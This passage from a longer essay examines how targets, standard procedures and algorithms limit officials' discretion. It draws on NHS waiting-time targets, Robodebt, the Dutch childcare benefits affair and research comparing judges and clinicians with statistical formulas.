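People can also meet a target without falsifying records. A major English hospital hit its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Citing a parliamentary inquiry, Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that this is probably an underestimate. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair that many patients could no longer book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead, because family doctors had to see patients within that time.

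This is what one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks, but a handful of bad cases can't show whether patients lost more than they gained overall. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) tried to find out in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries had followed the same health policy until 1999, and their waiting times had moved in similar ways. Only England then adopted the strict targets. Subtracting the Scottish change in waiting times from the English one should remove the effect of anything common to both countries.

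By this measure the targets cut the average wait for non-emergency treatment by 13 days. They cut the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, by 55 days. Much of the difference arose because Scottish waits grew longer. Propper and colleagues argue that English waits would also have grown without the targets, since waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar course to Scotland's. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), a separate analysis of the waiting lists, found that the comparison depended on whether it used published or unpublished data. With either, the share of people facing long waits in England fell relative to Scotland.

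More unusually, Propper and colleagues listed the ways in which hospitals might have faked the improvement or made other care worse to achieve it, and looked for traces of each. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, so the improvement did not seem to come from treating fewer people. Nor was there any sign that hospitals had neglected emergencies or sent patients home early, since the policy had no detectable effect on emergency admissions or length of stay. Moving long-waiting patients ahead of urgent ones should have made urgent patients wait longer and arrive in a worse state. The researchers found no evidence of such reordering, although the shortest waits did grow by about a day.

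Propper and colleagues did find some manipulation. Staff could suspend a patient who was supposedly unfit or unavailable for treatment, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or remove the patient from the list altogether. Only England had usable records of this, so they compared English hospitals that had many patients about to breach the limit with those that had few. They concluded that the suspensions and removals had not harmed patients' health, because death rates had not worsened and by some measures had improved. But death rates don't capture every serious harm, since a hospital could cause 25 people to lose their sight, or leave a suspended patient in pain, without any additional deaths.

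The four-hour limit in emergency departments is a harder test of this point, because it interfered with doctors' decisions about patients already in their care. *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a 2004 policy that required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours, later 95 per cent. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. Some hospitals had kept patients in ambulances outside until they were sure of meeting the limit.

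Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated the policy's effects from the bunching of patients around the limit. Such methods use the parts of the distribution far from the limit to estimate how the times would have been spread without it, and treat the difference as the policy's effect. A spike just inside a limit can come from real changes in treatment as well as from forgery. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, which looks like the distortion that critics had predicted. Yet mortality fell by 14 per cent, which forged departure times could not have caused.

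It is less clear whether fewer patients died because of the shorter waits or the extra admissions. Gruber and colleagues compared patients by how severe their condition was and how crowded the hospital was, and found that deaths fell most where waits fell most, not where admissions rose most. In a VoxEU column, they called this strong evidence that shorter waits saved lives, but said the comparison was not causal. A later study of more than five million patients in England fits their explanation. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*.

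The gains did not last. The Spectator's *We don't need targets to know the NHS is failing* (2024) cites a BBC analysis in which England last met the four-hour target in July 2015. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reports that the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven waiting-time targets by June 2024. It argues for fewer targets, based on how much care the service can provide. Managers can move effort towards a target, but they will still miss it if there are too few beds and nurses.

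### When the number becomes the goal

The staff in the examples so far may have known that a target was only a target. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen writes about people who forget this. One of Nguyen's relatives planned a long European holiday with two old friends, who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners because their Fitbits showed that they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that the friends never consciously decided that steps mattered more than the opera.

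His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's values are often rich and subtle, or still developing in that direction.
2. Their surroundings offer them simplified versions of those values, usually as numbers.
3. The simplified versions are crisp and clear, which gives them an advantage both when people reason privately and when they justify themselves to others.
4. The simplified versions therefore tend to take over people's reasoning about what to do.
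5. Part of governing oneself is to keep working out what exactly one values, in the light of one's own experience.
6. People whose reasoning a metric has taken over have handed that work to someone else, and no longer adjust their values to their own lives.

In the abstract for a talk at Ohio State University, Nguyen adds that the metrics usually serve some outside interest, such as an institution's need to manage people. But his conclusion doesn't depend on bad intentions or a bad metric. Walking is good for John and Shelley, but they have lost the habit of asking how much it is worth on this particular holiday.

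Nguyen doesn't object to scores themselves. In a passage from his book *The Score* (2026), quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026), he writes that catching fish is "the goal—but not the purpose—of fly-fishing". Trying to catch a fish makes him look closely at the river and notice which insects hatch when. He can pursue that goal all day, catch nothing, and still know that the day wasn't spoiled. A captured person can no longer set the goal aside. 99% Invisible's *The Score* retells his own case. Nobody told him to care about philosophy's rankings, but his colleagues talked in terms of them, and he came to assume that success meant climbing them. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession.

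The fourth step has the least evidence behind it, though it needs the most. Nguyen's cases are recognisable, but they don't show how often value capture happens or how long it lasts. At work it is also hard to tell apart from ordinary prudence, since someone who fears for her job will chase a number whether or not she believes in it. One test is to see what happens when the pressure is removed. When English ambulance services' target for less urgent calls lapsed for six months in 2004, their performance on those calls got worse. They had evidently been responding to the target and had not come to care about the response time for its own sake. Inspectors also heard a common complaint that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure. The staff who complained could plainly still tell a saved patient from a missed target, even though their complaint sounds like value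 capture.

John and Shelley are a better example because nobody paid them by the step. Their wristbands also updated the count all day, whereas the star ratings came out once a year. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, complains that Nguyen often conflates games with other things, and quotes Nguyen's admission that getting out of someone else's game is "incredibly hard" and that he has no great answer for how to do it.

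### What strangers gain from a shared number

Outsiders cannot easily check values that professionals have tailored to their own experience. Laurance makes this point in an opinion piece in the *Independent*, *This time, the doctors didn't know best*, against doctors who complained that targets interfered with their clinical freedom. For decades, he writes, that freedom had meant pushing routine patients to the back of the queue in favour of more urgent "(and more interesting)" ones, and some people waited up to two years. Patients at the back of the queue had no means of challenging the doctors' values, however rich and subtle those may have been. A maximum wait gave these patients a limit they could cite when they had waited too long.

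Publishing results seems to matter more than just measuring them. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published a ranking of hospitals by quality of care, gave the managers of a second group their results in private, and gave a third group nothing. Hospitals in the published group made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups. They didn't lose patients to better-ranked competitors, and their managers hadn't expected to. Managers with poor results acted because they worried about their hospitals' reputations. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, Bevan and Hamblin struggled to find official figures for the 8-minute ambulance target. Those they found were below 60 per cent, which would have earned an English service no stars, and hardly anyone seemed to have noticed.

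A shared target can also help people work together. Propper and colleagues cite research suggesting that a prominent target can give staff a common mission, at least where most people agree that something needs to improve.

Nguyen could accept all this. Marta can report her day count to the public without adopting it as her idea of good work, so the reply doesn't refute his claim about how value capture harms the people it affects. One obvious remedy is to let every office adjust its measure to its own experience, but the reply shows that claimants could then no longer compare offices. Outsiders can use a measure to hold an office to account because its staff can't tailor it, which is also why it doesn't fit anyone's values exactly.

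But numbers can hold people accountable only for what somebody has counted. Bevan and Hood point out that a three-star hospital could contain a scandalously poor clinical service. They cite the Bristol children's heart unit, where very high death rates in the 1990s would not have lowered a star rating. Staff there were distressed by what was happening, and a visiting inspector might have heard about it. So Bevan and Hood would keep the targets but add visits, independent audits of the data and some uncertainty about when and how inspectors will check.

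### How much discretion a target leaves

The fewer exceptions a target allows, the more discretion it takes away. An ambulance service could be late for a quarter of its category A calls and still pass. Its managers kept most of their discretion but used it to meet the target, and some allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in time. An emergency department could at first be late for only two patients in every hundred. A doctor could still watch a doubtful case for a fifth hour, but doing so would use up one of very few exceptions. In practice she had lost some discretion, and the fall in deaths suggests that patients were, on average, better off as a result. The limit on waits for planned admission allowed no exceptions.

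Staff who falsify records usually keep their discretion. Like the veterans' hospital doctors Lipsky described, they treat people as they see fit and make the paperwork fit the requirements. But voters and ministers can no longer see what the service is doing, so they cannot steer it.

Under value capture, Marta would still have the authority to excuse Mr Hale, but it would no longer occur to her that a case open for fourteen days might be good work. If her managers scrapped the bonus, a colleague who had only been protecting her pay would start phoning claimants again, while Marta would carry on as before. That would make capture the hardest of these changes to reverse. However, the ambulance and school studies mostly describe people like the colleague, who respond when the pressure changes.

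## How scripts and standard procedures remove judgement

A target discourages Marta from excusing Mr Hale, but she can still do it. A standard procedure can take the decision away from her altogether. An office usually does this through several small changes, and it can give a decent reason for each.

### From a phone call to a closed file

Suppose Marta's office replaces the phone call with an online form. Mr Hale has to choose one of four reasons for his lateness: hospital stay, bereavement, postal delay or other. He chooses hospital stay and enters the dates. The online form has no box where he can mention the stairs or say that he had nobody to post his form, so Marta never learns of either, though she could have used both. Whoever wrote "good cause" into the regulations was relying on people like her to recognise reasons that nobody had thought to list.

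A program then compares the dates of the stay with the deadline. If the stay covers the deadline, the claim is sorted as having good cause, and otherwise as having none. Mr Hale, who went home two days too early, is put in the same group as someone who left hospital the previous spring. The office no longer knows how narrowly he missed, which a supervisor could have used to pick out claimants like him and have someone phone them.

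Each branch leads to a single action, which for Mr Hale is to refuse the whole claim. Marta might have given him a week to get a letter from the ward, or paid him from the day the form arrived. To choose sensibly, she would need to know what a refusal would do to him. Another team in the building may know that he is two months behind with his rent, but nobody following the procedure would ask them.

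Marta can still depart from the procedure if her team leader approves a written justification, but the team leader hasn't spoken to Mr Hale. Marta soon learns to ask only about the clearest cases. When she lets a refusal pass that she thinks is wrong, the records don't show her doubt. Her managers could have used those doubts to correct the form, but they count the requests for permission and find hardly any.

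Because so few people request exceptions, the managers see little reason to keep paying for the exception route, and the next version of the software has no button for it. Mr Hale can appeal if he knows how and has the energy. The designers don't hear from the people who give up, although those people could have told them the most about what the form leaves out.

An office may take these steps in a different order. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, point out that when an organisation automates one step, it has to standardise the steps before it. They follow the Dutch student grants office from the 1960s onwards. Its first computers only stored data and printed officials' decisions. But printing from a template helped determine what officials could learn about a student, because the template required fixed categories, the categories led to a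 standard way of assessing applicants, and the standard assessment settled in advance which facts the office needed to collect.

### Why institutions want this

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic defence of rule-bound offices in *Economy and Society* (1922), though he also feared what they might do to human freedom. He wrote that a modern official decides "without regard for persons". The same facts should lead to the same result whatever the applicant's connections, and people should be able to predict that result. Weber thought that businesses in particular needed officials whose decisions they could predict, much as they needed reliable machines.

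Bovens and Zouridis describe officials in the old Dutch student grants office who knew their students and sometimes rang them up to ask how they were getting on. But the same officials could decide that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials working from a form with no field for sewing or cars would have treated these students better. *Digital discretion*, a literature review, suggests a general trade-off in which moving discretion into computers can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

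The American engineer Frederick Taylor instead wanted more output, and he thought managers would never get it while only the workers knew how to do the work. In *Shop Management* (1903) he wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and given to a planning department. Under his system, managers would study how the best workers did a job, turn what they learned into rules, and give each worker written instructions for the next day's task, including how long it should take.

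Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, attacked this separation of planning from doing in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that its main purpose was control. Once a planning department has the craftsman's knowledge, the employer can replace him with a cheaper worker and set the pace of work. Braverman thought the same thing was happening to clerks. Critics have replied that he underestimated how much workers resist and how often employers depend on their initiative. Lipsky's example of veterans' hospital doctors who evaded the rules on outpatients supports the critics. The Dutch grants office gives Braverman some support, because its staff complained after automation that they had been left with the equivalent of a conveyor-belt job.

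Standardising to protect the claimant, as Weber wanted, or to serve the employer, as Taylor wanted, can lead to the same online form. An office that introduces a procedure to treat claimants equally may later find that it can also dismiss half its caseworkers. Mr Hale needs someone to look for the cases that the form handles badly, but the saving on staff gives managers a reason not to look.

### From the street to the screen to the system

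Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of public agency by how far this process has gone.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supports the official | Leads the assessment | Decides |
| Human part in a single case | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |

By the early 1980s, grants officers were legally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that form processors could replace the officers. Later, students began to enter their own data, and the form processors started to disappear too.

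Discretion also disappeared from Dutch speeding fines, and it did so faster. Before 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning or a ticket. If the driver refused to pay, a prosecutor and then a judge could consider why he had been speeding and whether he had put anyone in danger. After 1990, cameras recorded number plates and a central agency sent out fixed fines without anyone assessing the case. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this. The agency at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice because it did not think drivers should be able to contact it.

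Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in these agencies passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. When designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, for example, they had to choose an interpretation, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a rule does so for every claimant, probably without meeting any of them, whereas a caseworker's misreading harms only her own claimants, who might do better with her colleague.

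The two authors welcome part of this change, since a computer cannot look out of the window to see who came by car. But they worry that the old safeguards, such as appeals and a superior's signature, apply to individual decisions, while the important choices now come earlier and look like technical work. They propose that parliament review the translation of laws into software, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses let citizens raise facts the system has no field for. They limit their argument to offices that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

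### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, shows what can happen when the designers' interpretation is wrong. Australian law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures, which came from employers, often covered a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared those figures with what people had reported when they claimed, and asked them to explain any difference online. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), if a person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. It treated the result as the person's fortnightly income and claimed back any benefit that such an income would have ruled out.

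Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit and truthfully reports zero earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and calculates that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she reported zero.

The size of her false debt depends on the benefit. As a simple example, the benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. She would then lose A$400 and keep A$100 on a fortnightly income of A$1,000. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the bill to A$5,720.

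If the employer had stated that she worked for only 13 fortnights, the same division would have correctly given A$2,000 for each of those fortnights and nothing for the rest. But employers did not have to give any period more precise than the financial year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by someone who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains that students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. On the invented benefit above, someone who earns A$400 every other fortnight and does not report it averages A$200, so the system finds no debt.

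The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand.

The error consists of one division, which doesn't require machine learning. In 2015, staff applied the rule by hand in a pilot and a manual version of the scheme. Automation increased the number of reviews. The department had previously checked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years.

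The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, which removed the usual ways of handling exceptions. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. It asked for earnings details up to five years old, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had processed. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces a whistleblower's complaint that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports from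 the Commission's hearings that staff who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended.

### What the inquiries and courts found

The Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The Commission also found that senior staff had measured the scheme's success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after debts were raised against them under the scheme.

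Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017 and concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the remaining four, and referred nobody to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

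The Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment on the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, and later undertook to repay what it had wrongly taken. It settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including up to A$475 million in compensation.

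### Whether discretion would have stopped Robodebt

The Commission found that taking the human element out of Robodebt was "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The old practice supports this finding, because officers had used averaging only occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the earnings had been regular. An officer who rang the woman in the example would quickly have learned that she had lost her job halfway through the year.

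Staff ran the 2015 version of the scheme manually, but it still produced debts based on averaged income. The Self Employed Australia extracts include the Commission's conclusion that 60 per cent of reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate if the full scheme repeated the pilot's results. Staff were instructed to raise a debt from the tax data when nobody replied. They needed the authority to refuse and enough time to find out what had happened.

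Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was outside the department and heard appeals against benefit decisions, did have authority, and they repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept sending letters to others. The Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions and that the agency tell senior staff about important ones.

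The law based the benefit on actual fortnightly income. This rule was fairly strict but not too rigid, and it protected people whose work was irregular. Officers who followed it had discretion only in Dworkin's weak sense, since they had to judge the evidence but could not choose a different test. The department replaced this lawful rule with a cheaper one. Giving caseworkers more discretion would have prevented many of the false debts, but so would an order from the top to obey the existing law.

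### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch tax officials ruined families by enforcing the law as the country's highest administrative court interpreted it. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs, and parents had to pay a share themselves. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share, the authority treated her as entitled to nothing for the whole year and demanded all the money back.

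Suppose that childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 80 per cent of it, and a mother can prove that she paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. A proportionate rule would accept costs of €9,500, set the benefit at €7,600 and ask her to return €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to return all €8,000. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble with the authority, many over far larger demands, and some lost their homes or jobs. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

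The affair involved an algorithm, and people often describe it as a scandal about one. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error. The highest-scoring applications went to an official for checking, without an explanation of the score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

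The all-or-nothing legal rule was older than the model and explains most of how badly families suffered. The model influenced whom officials checked, and the rule determined how much a family owed after a mistake. If the authority had chosen families by lottery and kept the rule, the victims would have been a different group, but each would still have owed €8,000 over a missing €500. If it had used the model with a proportionate rule, parents without Dutch nationality would still have suffered discrimination, but the mother in the example would have had a bill she could probably pay.

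Officials' discretion in this case could harm families as well as protect them. In the best-known episode, in 2014, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and chose to stop the benefits of more than 200 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. Officials had wide freedom to suspect people, but colleagues who handled the resulting debts maintained that the law did not allow them to be lenient. In October 2019 the court reversed its earlier view and ruled that the authority could take proportion into account.

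Officials could therefore have reduced the demands years earlier if they and the court had read the law that way. In 2017 a lawyer inside the authority advised that it had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. Parliament changed the benefits law in 2020 to allow for cases of hardship, 18 years after Bovens and Zouridis had recommended hardship clauses for Dutch agencies of this kind. Such a clause would have helped the mother who was €500 short, but a strict rule against stopping a benefit without evidence against the recipient would have been more useful to the Eindhoven families.

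## When rules and algorithms decide better than people

The Eindhoven families would have been better off if officials had had less discretion. How often less discretion helps depends partly on how well officials judge individual cases. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment since the 1950s, mostly by comparing professionals' judgments with the results of formulas simple enough to work out on paper.

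### Clinicians against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, a professional considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula fixed in advance produces the forecast, so any clerk who applies it gets the same answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that had compared the two, on questions such as how students would do at college or whether prisoners would reoffend on parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professional or better.

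In 2000, Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between formulas and professionals with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. Experienced professionals fared no better against the formulas than less experienced ones. Professionals also did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview, so Marta's phone call may not improve her forecasts.

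Researchers can make these comparisons only where they can later check the forecast. They could find out whether Mr Hale goes on to claim money he isn't owed, but no later event will settle whether he had good cause for sending his form late, because that depends on how someone applies a standard. The research therefore gives more direct support for using a formula to score fraud risk than for using one to decide which late forms to excuse.

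### Why consistency helps

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated how individual clinicians diagnosed patients from a personality test. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians. They used no information that the clinicians didn't have, but they applied each clinician's usual approach the same way every time.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the word for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. They describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. Its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent, as it would be if one quoted $9,500 and the other $16,700. They also discuss a study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges unanimously chose prison in only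 three cases.

The cost of noise follows from a standard equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that claimants in identical circumstances should each receive €1,000. If caseworkers award €1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of €300, their mean squared error is 90,000. A formula that always pays €1,100 is wrong by €100 every time, but its mean squared error is only 10,000.

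Noise matters for fairness too. Marta excused Mr Hale when a colleague might have refused, so his income depended on who handled his file. But a noise study measures disagreement, and underwriters who agree perfectly can all be wrong. The equation also doesn't account for who bears the errors. Robodebt was very consistent, but it repeatedly issued false debts to people with irregular earnings.

### Predicting what jailed defendants would have done

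American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should await trial in jail or at home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past cases to predict what defendants would do if released, and compared decisions based on its predictions with those of judges. Their main data came from New York City, where judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using the model could have cut missed court appearances by 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by 42.0 per cent without increasing missed appearances.

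Comparing a model's decisions with those of judges is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. If the model would release someone whom the judge jailed, the records contain no outcome to check. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes a way round this that uses differences in leniency between judges.

Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to a lenient judge and another 100 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one 80. Researchers know which of the lenient judge's 90 missed court, so they can have the model pick the 10 riskiest and treat those 10 as jailed. That leaves 80 people released, as many as the strict judge released. If 9 of them missed court, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge. The comparison is fair because random assignment should make the two groups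 alike.

This method can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even the lenient judge jailed. To estimate the effect of giving the model every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. A judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that isn't in the records, so the figures of 24.7 and 42.0 per cent are less certain than the comparison between judges. Kleinberg and colleagues also examined how the judges decided, and found that one important problem seemed to be that judges treated noise as useful information.

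### Judges who overrule a score

A judge who sees a score might combine its consistency with her own knowledge of the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool added up points for facts such as age at first arrest and past convictions, and recommended jail for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges released 54 per cent of those it recommended jailing and jailed 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

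A judge may override a score just because she is more lenient than its designers. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the score would have achieved at her release rate. To estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants, they looked at how misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) varied between judges with different release rates, and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. They repeated this for the defendants below each of a series of score cut-offs.

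They estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the score. On average, the defendants whom judges released missed court or were arrested again at a rate 2.4 percentage points higher than under the score. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 points. The rate among the defendants whom judges released was 15.9 per cent, slightly higher than the estimated 14.7 per cent if the city had released everyone.

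These results depend on random assignment and on the extended trend. Without either, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. But Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the trend in several other ways, counted only violent crime, or weighted offences by their social cost.

Machine learning contributed little to this result. The city's tool was a points table, and a machine-learning model would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points. Courts could have had most of the benefit from a printed table, provided that judges followed it.

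The 10 per cent of judges who beat the score seem to have done so by making better use of facts it left out. They overrode it no less often than their colleagues and treated the facts it contained in much the same way. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong predictor of risk. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

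Angelova and colleagues also built models that imitated the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than their models, but the better judges outperformed theirs, so something these judges knew about individual defendants was improving their decisions.

A court might therefore want to let only its better judges override the score, but it would have trouble identifying them. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who was in it. Performance tended to persist from the first half of a judge's cases to the second, but most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rely on.

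### Broken legs

Meehl knew that formulas leave out relevant facts. He imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because few people in its data had one, so it would be silly to stick to its prediction.

This example justifies overruling a formula only when the formula is probably wrong about a case, though people can easily take it as permission to do so whenever they have a feeling about one. Suppose a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right in 80 cases out of 100. If a caseworker reverses ten of them at random, she will correct about two mistakes and create about eight. To improve on the formula, she has to find cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall. An out-of-state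 address doesn't identify such cases the way a broken leg clearly does.

Mr Hale's trouble with the stairs closely resembles the broken-leg case. Marta can check it, and it bears directly on whether he could post a form. An impression that he sounded honest would be much weaker grounds. Each such fact may be too rare to inform a formula, but there are so many of them that an office can't solve the problem by adding a box for stairs.

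Other research on overrides is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse staff. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more. People with relevant expertise may have good reasons to depart from a rule, but how often they do so doesn't show whether their reasons are good.

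### Social workers with information the score lacked

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in which people used a score well without following it closely. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They had minutes to decide on each report and could investigate about 30 per cent of them. For about half of households, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and households that were reported again stayed in their original group.

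The score summarised a family's past contact with social services. It took no account of the new allegation, which only the workers knew about.

Grimon and Mills measured harm through later hospital visits of six kinds associated with abuse or neglect, including injuries. Children in the group with the score did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index that combined all six (p = 0.046), and their hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower (p = 0.068). These results are encouraging but not overwhelming, because the p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and Grimon and Mills had named the six outcomes in advance but not how they would combine them. They detected no significant change in how often people reported the children again.

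Teams with the tool chose differently among children with similar scores. They still investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate as teams without it, and the total number of investigations did not rise, so the benefit did not come from investigating more high-scoring children. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than those passed over by teams without the tool. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they investigated, compared with 6 per cent without the tool.

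The teams had good reasons to depart from the score. State law required them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and prevented them from investigating a family with a long history if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect. Some high-scoring children had recently had an investigation, so another might have added little. The teams' notes suggest that the score freed them to think about such circumstances. With it, they wrote more often about siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. Most of the reduction in harm came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams noted uncertainty.

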